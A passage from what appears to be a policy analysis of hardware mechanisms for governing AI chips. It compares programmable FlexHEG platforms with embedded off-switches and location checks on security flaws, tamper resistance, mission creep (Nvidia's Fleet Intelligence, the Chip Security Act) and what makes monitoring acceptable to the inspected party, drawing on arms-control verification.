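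Nvidia had a similar problem with its Tegra mobile chips. *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, a record from the US standards agency NIST, describes a memory-handling error in the boot code of some Tegra processors released before 2016. The error let someone with physical access run unverified programs. Cisco (2018) protected its own products with an update that permanently disabled the recovery mode containing the error. Toradex, which sells small computer modules, announced in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that it planned to do nothing, since the flaw mattered only to customers who used secure boot. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in the read-only boot code of Apple chips used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Exploiting it also required physical access, and Apple could not repair phones it had already sold.

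These boot-code flaws are the best evidence against relying on simplicity alone. Boot code does a limited job and its designers know they cannot correct it later, yet three large companies made mistakes in it. An off-switch made entirely of fixed circuits could not be corrected either, so fixing a design error would require new chips, which would take years.

A platform could do much better if the flaw is in updatable code. If programmers needed 30 days to write a patch, and devices had to renew their rules every 90 days, the patch would reach every working device within about 120 days. But a platform also has read-only boot code, which starts the chain of signature checks, and a flaw there is as permanent as it would be in an off-switch. Cisco's response shows that a later update can sometimes block access to such a flaw, if the designers left something they can change.

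Patching also works less well when the chip's owner is the adversary. The owner may prefer to leave a flaw unpatched, and has a strong incentive not to report one he discovers. Forced renewals solve the problem of owners declining patches, but not the problem of unreported flaws.

The advisories show that such flaws occur, how many products they can affect and whether vendors could repair them, but none of these cases provides a failure rate for guarantee processors. Researchers examine Intel's and Apple's chips closely because so many people use them, and there is no comparable record for a small governance mechanism examined as closely. The claim that a guarantee processor would have a record similar to those chips is an inference from its resemblance to the Management Engine.

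### One audited base or several separate additions

Supporters of platforms can also use Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to argue their side. A government that wants a location check, a licence and a cluster limit will get three mechanisms rather than one small one, each with its own way of storing keys and checking signatures, and perhaps each from a different supplier.

Suppose each of the three mechanisms needs 10,000 lines of code, 7,000 of which do work common to all three. A platform does that work once in a shared base, but the base also has to load policy modules and keep them apart, so it might need 10,000 lines, plus 3,000 for each of the three modules. The separate mechanisms then total 30,000 lines and the platform totals 19,000. If there is an average of one exploitable flaw in every 50,000 lines, the expected number of flaws is 0.6 for the separate mechanisms and 0.38 for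 the platform. The chance of at least one flaw is 45 per cent for the separate mechanisms and 32 per cent for the platform.

The platform is less likely to have a flaw, but a flaw in its base defeats all three functions. Weighting each flaw by the number of functions it defeats gives

separate mechanisms: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

platform: 0.2 × 3 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.78,

where 0.2 is the expected number of flaws in the base and 0.18 the number in the modules. On these assumptions the platform does more damage on average. If a thorough audit halved the number of flaws in the base, the platform's figure would fall to 0.48 and it would be the better choice.

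The reply is strong, but it depends on the quality of the audit and on the platform staying small. NCC Group's audit of Caliptra shows that a shared, open-source base can attract outside scrutiny that a chipmaker's private firmware might not get, but it doesn't show that such a base has half as many flaws. The calculation is also for a small platform with three simple modules. FlexHEG's full workload checks would require much more code, and the platform might then lose its size advantage too.

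### One enclosed processor or thousands of blocks

Some attacks do not depend on a mistake in the code. In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the confidential-computing modes of Intel and AMD server processors. TEE.fail worked on fully updated machines and exposed attestation keys that the researchers could also use to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand attacks of this kind. That may be acceptable to a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security, but it is a serious problem for chip governance, where the inspected party controls the building. The software version of FlexHEG would rely on this type of hardware.

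The full version of FlexHEG relies on its enclosure to keep such attackers out. The evidence that enclosures work is mixed. Petrie and Aarne found no public break of the four products with the highest US rating, but the makers publish little about how their defences work, so outsiders can't judge whether any breaks have gone unreported. Researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from the older IBM 4758 through commands that its software accepted, without opening the casing. A stronger enclosure would not have stopped them, so economy of mechanism still matters for the code inside.

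The off-switch replaces the single strong barrier with thousands of weak ones. If an attacker has to disable 5,000 blocks on a chip, and each attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the surrounding circuits intact, the chance that the chip survives is

0.999^5,000 = 0.0067, or 0.7 per cent.

An attacker would ruin about 149 chips for each one he unlocked. But if he raised his success rate to 99.99 per cent, 61 per cent of the chips would survive. The protection therefore depends strongly on a rate that no one has measured. Circuits on advanced chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, which makes the attack harder.

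Copies of a block don't protect against an error in the design they all share. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography or no random numbers. Each alternative has its own weakness. For example, the version without random numbers records its progress by permanently altering tiny switches, and it may depend on a voltage source outside the block that an attacker could disable. Still, an attacker would have to defeat most of the designs to use the chip, whereas one flaw might be enough to take over a guarantee processor.

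Redundant blocks can only protect the use of the chip, though, and don't stop anyone from reading the data on it. A platform that must also keep data secret needs an enclosure anyway, and Petrie lists enclosures as a possible further defence for the off-switch too.

### Which adversary each design has to withstand

How strong the casing must be depends on what the adversary wants and whether he minds being caught. Petrie and Aarne distinguish four situations.

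| Use of the platform | Likely adversary | Scale of the attack | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | A company acting secretly | A small number of trusted employees | Tamper evidence and random inspections |
| Verifying a treaty | A state acting secretly | Possibly hundreds of specialists | Tamper evidence, inspections and intelligence work |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state acting secretly or openly | Possibly thousands of specialists | A tamper response that disables the accelerator |
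| Protecting a model's weights | An outside thief or a rogue employee | One device may be enough | A tamper response that erases data and keys |

Tamper evidence can work well against a company or state that needs to cheat on a large scale and stay hidden. Suppose an owner has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 50 at random. The chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent. Seals can fail, and researchers have reported defeating some of those used during the Cold War, but even if the seals reveal tampering only half the time, the chance of catching the owner is 92 per cent. If the owner has opened only one device to steal a model, however, the same inspection has a 0.05 per cent chance of including it. The owner might also report the device lost before the inspectors arrive.

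A seal that reveals tampering does not deter an openly defiant state. Stopping such a state requires a tamper response, which adds another attack surface. A device that can destroy an expensive accelerator may do so by mistake, and a saboteur may try to trigger it. Erasing keys is less destructive, but it prevents future use only if the accelerator cannot run without something the keys protect. Petrie and Aarne mention encrypting the firmware for this purpose, but they point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a working copy, which would unlock every device.

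Purpose-bound mechanisms face narrower threats. A smuggler who defeats a location check gains only what the chip is worth in the forbidden country, so the check may be secure enough if tampering costs more than that. The off-switch is meant mainly to withstand a secret project, and Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as a more ambitious case.

A platform's designers cannot settle on one adversary in this way, because an update can change what the device is for. A government might install FlexHEG devices with tamper-evident casings to check companies' reports, and later load rules that enforce a treaty. The new rules would reach the devices within months. The adversary would then be a state with thousands of specialists and no need to hide, but the devices would still have the casings built for checking companies' reports.

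## How a mechanism acquires new purposes

Mission creep means using a mechanism for purposes beyond those for which people accepted it. It may leave a device with a casing too weak for its new purpose, and its owner under rules he never accepted. Programmable platforms look especially prone to it because they are designed to let someone change the rules. A mechanism with one fixed function can also acquire new purposes, usually without any change to the chip.

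### Mission creep and openly agreed expansion

In data systems, this problem is usually called function creep. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observes that most authors use the term without defining it, and take it to mean that a system gradually does more than it was made to do. Gradual growth isn't obviously bad, so he asks why the term is used as a criticism. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in a system's proper activity.

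A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing. Using a cluster limit's connection records to find out which companies work together is transformative, while raising the limit from 1,000 chips to 2,000 is not. A change is imperceptible if each step looks too small to need a decision. People can then object that nobody debated the result.

An openly agreed expansion isn't mission creep, because everyone whose acceptance mattered the first time knows that the purpose is new and can refuse it. This would be true if five states all voted to add a capability test to devices that previously only counted operations, however intrusive the test was.

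A harder case is a change that three states openly impose on the other two. Koops's "imperceptibly" doesn't apply, because everyone noticed the change. It is still mission creep for the two outvoted states, because they are now subject to a purpose they never accepted. Publicity, which is a good remedy for unnoticed changes, does little for an owner who has been outvoted.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues, in response to Koops, that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because the ability to add functions is one of their core features. This is a fair description of a programmable platform, but if every added function counts as creep, the term no longer distinguishes rules the owner agreed to from rules he didn't.

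### Four routes to a new purpose

A mechanism can acquire a new purpose through a new policy module, a new use of data it already produces, a refusal to issue licences, or a new legal mandate. Only the policy module needs a programmable platform.

**A new policy module** changes what the device itself does. Suppose owners accepted FlexHEG devices to count the operations in large training runs. The signers could later load a module that detects models trained on particular documents, or one that reports whose jobs are running. The module can use anything the device is able to measure. A chipmaker that can sign new firmware can sometimes repurpose a supposedly single-purpose mechanism in the same way, in which case the chip was in effect already a programmable platform.

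**A new use of existing data** requires no new code on the chip. Suppose a network of landmark servers checks every chip once a day to confirm that it isn't in China. The records show 20,000 of a company's chips in Malaysia in January and 50,000 by June. Officials can work out from these records that the company has more than doubled its capacity in five months. A trade negotiator, a competitor or a military planner might want to know this, but the owner agreed only to an anti-smuggling check.

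A FlexHEG device stores much more data that someone might reuse than a location check does, but it can release just a signed yes or no, which a regulator can't use for much else. A well-designed platform may therefore be less prone to data reuse than a location check, until someone loads a module that releases more.

An issuer can refuse a licence for any purpose. An embedded off-switch checks whether a licence is genuine but cannot detect why the issuer granted or withheld it. An issuer that promised to refuse licences only for smuggled chips could, a year later, refuse to renew a licence until the chip's owner dropped a particular customer or handed over a copy of a model. A government could refuse licences until another government gave way in a trade dispute. The circuitry would be the same in every case, so fixing the function in silicon offers no protection against these new uses.

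The off-switch has some practical limits as a tool of abuse. It stops all work on the chip, and the issuer has to find out by other means whether the owner has met its demands. Owners also notice immediately when their chips stop, so the switch is hard to abuse without their knowledge. But the threat of a shutdown may be enough to make an owner comply, and if the owner gives in quietly, nobody else may learn of it.

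Control of the servers in a location check can have the same effect. If the chips slow themselves down when they can't prove where they are, the server operator can slow them down by not answering. If the chips only sign replies, not answering won't slow them down, but the operator can still report a chip as unverified, and the owner may lose support or future orders as a result. The operator can also change which countries are forbidden, since in this version the list is on the server, not in the chip.

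**A new legal mandate** changes what people must do with a mechanism. If a law made FlexHEG's signed claims a condition of running a data centre, a mechanism that began as a way to reassure customers would then be used to police the data centre's owner.

A platform carries extra risk partly because a new module can open up the other routes to new purposes. The module can start recording data that officials later reuse, or add a licence requirement to a device that had none. Abuse of a purpose-bound mechanism is limited to what the mechanism can already measure or stop. For example, no law can make a simple location check reveal what data was used to train a model.

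### Fleet Intelligence, from monitoring tool to audit tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence acquired a new purpose in about a year, without anyone having to load a new rule into a chip. According to Infobae, Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling. The capability was therefore public from the start, but Nvidia had not presented it as a way to enforce export controls.

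According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool became generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and nobody has altered its configuration. An owner can check what the program collects because it is open source, but that doesn't limit what Nvidia or a government does with the data afterwards.

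Nvidia then added a commercial incentive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Enrolment otherwise remained voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software.

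On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The tool would verify which chips the providers had, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The announcement came in the week that members of Congress were due to question Nvidia's chief executive about how its chips had reached China, so the company was probably responding at least partly to political pressure.

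The requirement is still loosely defined. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each equalled three H100s, they would make up only about 2 per cent of the world's stock at the start of 2026.

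Whether this was mission creep depends on when and why a provider installed the software. A provider that installed it in early 2026 to look for failing chips accepted a tool that served its own needs. If that provider must now use the tool to satisfy American auditors, this is mission creep, because the tool has a different kind of purpose and the provider has had no say beyond giving up Nvidia's business. A provider that first installs the tool because of the November requirement at least knows what it is for. The final change was also public, so it fits Koops's definition less well than the earlier steps, in which the tool went from optional to advantageous without becoming compulsory.

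The case combines a new use of existing data with a new mandate, although the mandate came from the seller rather than a law. The mechanism could acquire a further purpose. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access to chips, and it needs to know more than the chips' locations to enforce them. Officials may therefore also want cloud providers to report on their customers, and it would be convenient to start with software the providers already have to run.

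Supporters of location checks see this kind of reuse as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, notes that modern GPUs already have attestation, which Nvidia markets for confidential computing. The group argues that a software update could extend attestation to location without introducing new vulnerabilities in the hardware. But governments would then be using the feature to check on customers who bought it to keep their data private.

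### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May of that year, would turn a seller's condition into a legal duty if Congress passed it. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In a much wider second stage, the Secretary would have to study additional mechanisms within a year, including some to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary thought appropriate. The study would have to cover ways of verifying workloads and of modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips. Exporters would then have to add whichever mechanisms the Secretary judged appropriate.

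Someone who accepted this bill as an anti-smuggling measure could therefore have ended up with workload checks and something close to an off-switch, without another vote in Congress. A marked-up U.S. House draft renamed these "secondary requirements" as "enhancements", but the milder term does not by itself narrow them.

In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a narrower version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It requires a mechanism that can verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and allows site inspections, declarations by reliable companies or timed signals to a landmark server. It drops the open-ended reference to foreign policy, as well as workload verification and the modification of illicitly acquired chips. The Secretary could still require further mechanisms, but only after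 consulting the public and reporting to Congress. These steps make later expansion more transparent, though a foreign owner would still have no vote on it.

The amendment's clause on off-switches bars anyone from reading the Act as *directing* the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working in certain places), but it doesn't forbid the Secretary to require either. The same list of exceptions preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, but the June 2026 wording is weaker than a prohibition.

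The amendment also leaves room for new uses of a narrow mechanism, none of which would need a programmable chip. The Secretary could add countries to the list of forbidden destinations and set different requirements for different regions and parties. The Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the Act covers, and the amendment does not specify what the record may be used for.

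The chip industry has mainly objected on other grounds. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. CCIA and other trade associations urged Congress in a joint letter to have technical experts evaluate the proposals before it wrote any requirements into law.

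The claim about feasibility now looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would itself require some customers to verify their chips' locations. The warning about trust is harder to dismiss, because a foreign buyer may believe that the mechanism works and still worry about what Washington will use it for next.

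The Act has broad support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Bill Huizenga's office. By 4 December 2026 the last of the congressional leaders whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that the text had undergone "minimal changes". The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The final bill had not yet been released, so the wording on kill switches could still differ from the June version.

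### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill the following year, under which advanced chips would need operating licences. According to Infobae, each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If Congress passed both measures, the United States would go within a few years from locating chips to being able to disable them.

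Foster said at the beginning where that sequence would lead, though it looks like creep. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported that his 2025 plan already had both parts. Chips would report their rough location, and they would not start without the proper export licence. The second function was technically harder, and he proposed to discuss it in more detail with the chipmakers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which names him among its original sponsors, came soon afterwards.

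On balance, this is not mission creep. Foster stated the aim publicly, the location measure came first, and Congress would have to debate and pass a separate bill to add the licence. Opponents therefore have a fair chance to object to the licence as a licence.

The location law could still make the licence easier to pass. Officials would already have a register of chips and users, and owners would be used to connecting their chips to an outside server. A member of Congress who voted for location checks because the checks couldn't disable anything might reasonably feel that this vote had weakened the case against the licence. But the licence would still be proposed openly, which is different from changing a mechanism's purpose without asking anyone.

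The judgement would change if the Commerce Department introduced licences as an enhancement under the Chip Security Act, without a new bill. It would also change if Congress approved licences to stop smuggling and the issuer then refused them for unrelated reasons. Nvidia has rejected the function outright. *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, August 2025) quoted the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its main argument was that hackers could use them, which is a separate objection from abuse by the legitimate issuer.

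### What the FlexHEG proposals do about abuse

Petrie and colleagues admit that whoever controlled a global system built on FlexHEG could abuse it. Their two main replies are to require many states to approve new rules, and to build devices that only verify. Each guards against some routes to abuse but leaves others open.

| Route | Approval by many states | Verification-only devices |
|---|---|---|
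| New policy module | Blocks it, unless enough signers want it | The owner can decline to install it |
| New use of data | Does not block it | Limits it to what the owner has shown |
| Refused licence | Helps if a few signatures can renew a licence, and does harm if renewal needs all of them | Blocks it on the chip, but a seller can still refuse new chips |
| New legal mandate | Does not block a state's own laws | Does not block it |

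Requiring approval from many states works best against a new policy module that only one government wants, and works badly when enough signers share the improper purpose. A veto protects a state from an alliance of its rivals, but all the governments might want to monitor how their own political opponents use AI, and those opponents are not signers and cannot block the module.

For licences, requiring more signatures can make abuse easier. A module needs enough people to agree before it can do harm, whereas a licence does harm when too few people agree to renew it. Suppose that each of five issuers has a 10 per cent chance of withholding its signature for an improper reason, and that they decide independently. If renewal needs three signatures, at least three issuers must withhold theirs to stop the chip, and the chance of this is

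10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.9 per cent.

This is much better than the 10 per cent chance with a single issuer. But if renewal needs all five signatures, any one issuer can stop the chip, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. If the same rule applied to licences, the veto that protects a state from hostile modules would therefore also let any other state stop its chips. Requiring fewer signatures for renewal, as with extensions of old rules, would reduce this danger, but it would also make it easier for a state that broke the agreement to renew its own chips' licences.

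Multilateral approval gives little protection once data has left the device. The signers decide which code runs, but the recipient of a report can copy it or pass it to another agency without asking the other signers. Multilateral approval also does not stop a state from legally requiring every data centre on its territory to hand over reports that the device can already produce.

Verification-only devices protect the owner better, as long as nobody can force the owner to install an update. The owner can refuse a new module, and there is no licence for anyone to withhold. But if the hardware has an interlock that can block data, only the current software limits the device to verification, and a government could order the owner to install different software.

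Fleet Intelligence shows the weakness of this reply. By Nvidia's account the tool cannot disable a chip, so it counts as verification-only. Nvidia still made enrolment a condition of partner status and later compulsory for some customers, which it could do because those customers wanted to keep buying its chips. A supplier or government with that much bargaining power can penalise an owner who withholds a report almost as effectively as if it switched off his chips, though usually more slowly, because the chips he already has keep working.

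The issuer could also build some of that delay into a licence. If it renewed year-long licences every month, an owner would have at least 11 months left after a refusal. That might be enough time to go to court or find other chips, but a smuggler could also keep using chips for that long.

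## What makes a mechanism acceptable to the party it inspects

Nvidia could impose Fleet Intelligence on some customers because they wanted to keep buying its chips. A state that can make its own chips, or is willing to do without foreign ones, doesn't have to accept a mechanism it distrusts. An agreement between rival states therefore depends on what the inspected party can check for itself. That party will want to know what information the device can obtain, what it sends out, whether it can stop the chip, and whether any of this can change after installation.

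### What the owner would have to check

An owner can check what information a device can access by tracing which of the chip's signals reach it. He can check whether the device can stop the chip by looking for any way it could interrupt the chip's power, clock or data, and by testing what happens when he disconnects the device from the outside world.

The owner can record every outgoing message, because they all travel over his cables. But he can't read encrypted messages, and even an ordinary signature can carry hidden data. Many signing methods use a fresh random number each time, which a dishonest chipmaker could make the device replace with 32 bytes of secret data. At one location check a day, this would leak about 12 kilobytes a year, far too little to steal a model with 200 gigabytes of weights. But 32 bytes is enough for a key that decrypts those weights, if the device can reach the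 key. A signing method that allows only one valid signature per challenge would leave no room in the signature for hidden data.

| What the owner wants to know | Location check | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it learn? | Nothing about the work, if its hardware is isolated from the rest of the chip | Nothing about the work | Potentially the weights, the data and the program |
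| What does it send out? | Signed replies, whose timing shows roughly where the chip is | Random numbers that request a licence | Signed claims about the work |
| Can it stop the chip? | No, if the landmark does the timing and the hardware cannot interrupt the chip | Yes | Yes, if it has an interlock that can block data |
| Can this change later? | Yes, if someone can sign new firmware | The circuits cannot change, but the issuer's reasons for refusing a licence can | Yes, by design |

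The hardest thing for an owner to accept about a programmable platform is that it can be changed. One thorough examination of a mechanism built entirely in fixed circuits covers everything it will ever be able to do, whereas an examination of a platform covers only its present code. The platform's owner also has to trust whoever signs later code, including future governments.

Suppose an owner is 99 per cent confident that any one update is harmless, and updates arrive every three months for five years. If the risks are independent, his confidence that all 20 updates are harmless is 0.99^20, or 82 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident about all of them, he would need to be 99.95 per cent confident about each. He can examine an update before he installs it, but if the chip locks when the old rules expire, he has to accept the update by then or lose the use of the chip. But updates can also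 remove a backdoor once somebody discovers it.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspection

A state that intends to honor an agreement can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so, because access that reveals cheating can also reveal how to attack the inspected state. They consider the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival see enough.

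In their model, state B can secretly try to arm while state A monitors it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. An agreement saves the two sides a total of S by avoiding an arms race, and A can offer B up to this amount for complying. G is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if A caught and punished it. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, an agreement can deter B from cheating if

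[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what B expects to gain from trying to arm. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5, so τ must be at least 0.44. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on monitoring, which must not give A such a military advantage that A would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. If the access needed for a 44 per cent chance of detection would give A that much of an advantage, no agreement is possible. But if monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states in this model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, even if detection was not certain.

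Iraq, one of the main cases, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman describe such secrets as "colocated" with what the inspectors need to see.

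In negotiations over the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed that inspectors could go almost anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this on its own territory. American officials later devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. The sensor was in effect a purpose-bound mechanism. Both sides knew it would miss some violations but considered it good enough.

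### The same trade-off for AI chips

A mechanism with a narrow function can still reveal information of military value. A location check on a commercial data centre in Malaysia may reveal only an address that is already public, but the same check on a secret military data centre could give an enemy the location it would need to bomb it.

The off-switch reveals almost nothing about a state's data, but it lets whoever issues the licences disable a rival's chips during a war. Coe and Vaynman's model is about information, but the power to stop chips would affect its security requirement in much the same way, because that power makes conflict more attractive to the issuer. A state could therefore reject the off-switch on security grounds.

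A FlexHEG device that works as intended could confirm that a developer kept to a training limit and reveal nothing else, which would almost remove the trade-off. But its guarantee processor stays next to all the developer's secrets for years, whereas a human inspector leaves after a few days. If someone has compromised the processor, it could be much worse for the owner than an inspection. An isolated location check has less scope to reveal more than it is supposed to.

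Coe and Vaynman also consider having a third party do the monitoring and report only whether a state has complied. This works only if both sides trust the third party, but the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could agree on a human third party, so they want FlexHEG to fill that role. The states would then have to trust the device instead of an organisation.

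A state may reject an agreement even if the monitoring device is trustworthy. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that some arms-control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equally strong and can hurt each other. An AI race might leave one side with a lasting monopoly, so a state that expects to win may not want an agreement, however discreet the monitoring is. The chips also have valuable civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general dilemma that states may want to limit a technology's military use without giving up its civilian benefits.

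### Checking a warhead with an Apple IIe

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. They want to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead before its owner dismantles it. They could do this by measuring its radiation, but the full measurements would reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, analyses them internally and shows only whether the object passed.

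The host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch for faking a pass. It is hard to satisfy both. Alexander Glaser, who works on such devices, explained in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host that builds the equipment and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that after about thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a barrier that both sides would accept, which they attribute to distrust of the electronics. Most earlier designs were meant to be simple, but one ran Windows XP.

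Kütt and Glaser's own barrier uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs, so both sides can compare a chip with a public diagram. Kütt and Glaser think a hidden backdoor is implausible in a chip whose makers had no idea anyone would use it to inspect warheads. They added a standard radiation detector and two circuit cards, and published the cards' designs.

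The barrier first records gamma rays from a trusted reference object, then does the same for the object under inspection. It sorts each set of readings by energy into 12 bins and calculates

χ² = Σ (M − T)² ÷ T,

where T is the count in a bin for the reference object and M is the count for the inspected one. If two of the bins held 100 and 400 counts for the reference, and 110 and 390 for the inspected object, they would add 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 to the total. Counts of 160 and 340 would add 36 + 9 = 45, which suggests a different object. The two sides agree in advance on the highest score that passes.

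Kütt and Glaser tested the barrier on small laboratory sources of radioactive sodium and caesium, not on warheads. Averaged over 150 measurements, its readings were essentially as good as those of a modern commercial system. It could also detect subtle differences between objects in two to three minutes, the time it takes to collect 262,144 gamma rays at about 2,000 a second. This shows that a processor simple enough for both sides to examine can make these measurements, but not that two nuclear states would accept the result. The barrier also has to store the reference measurements, which are secret.

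The comparison with the 6502 is encouraging for simple purpose-bound mechanisms. One of the off-switch's security blocks has up to 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as the 6502. A guarantee processor of the size Petrie and Aarne want might have roughly 100,000 times as many as the 6502. However, the security blocks are in a modern chip whose parts are far smaller than the 6502's, so they are much harder to examine than their transistor count suggests.

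Other parts of the analogy fail for both designs. The Apple IIe can record at most 20,000 gamma rays a second, each as a single byte, while an H100 can move 128 billion bytes a second over PCIe alone. An old processor therefore can't supervise an AI chip, and the designers of a new one would know what it was for. A warhead inspection takes minutes, with both sides watching, whereas an AI chip runs unattended for years in its owner's building. The barrier runs one agreed test on an existing physical object, while a platform would have to run tests that nobody has written yet.

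Some researchers doubt that examining the transistors is enough. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d’Errico (2020) warn that someone can alter hardware below the transistor level. They built a sensor that does not depend on trusted electronics. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an analogue information barrier. These approaches suit a radiation sensor, but a guarantee processor has to compute.

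### China's questions about the H20

Chinese officials raised concerns about tracking and remote shutdown in July 2025, before any law required either. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules (Caixin Global, 2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks" in the chip and, according to Fortune (2025), told it to explain them and submit relevant materials.

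The regulator's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gave two reasons for concern: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the first as a reference to the Chip Security Act, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentioned Senator Cotton's bill. The notice did not identify a particular flaw in the H20, and Nvidia could have mature shutdown technology without having put it in that chip.

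Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". This answers the concern about shutdown more directly than the one about location, since someone could estimate where a chip is without controlling it. Less than five months later, the company presented Fleet Intelligence, software that can show what country a chip is in. This shows that the regulator was right that tracking was feasible, though it does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because customers install the software themselves.

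Chinese officials then reportedly urged local companies to avoid the H20. Nvidia reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, even though Washington halted the sales before the quarter ended. In the quarter to October, sales were about $50 million, although Washington was allowing them again by then. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that large orders had not arrived because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Fear of backdoors may therefore explain only part of the fall, and China also had a commercial reason to steer its companies towards Chinese chips.

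Even so, the episode is good evidence that a narrow function does not make a mechanism acceptable. The bill that worried the regulator mainly concerned location, and nobody was proposing a programmable platform. The problem was that an American company made the chip and signed its firmware, and the regulator had no way to confirm the company's denial.

### Letting rivals design and build the device

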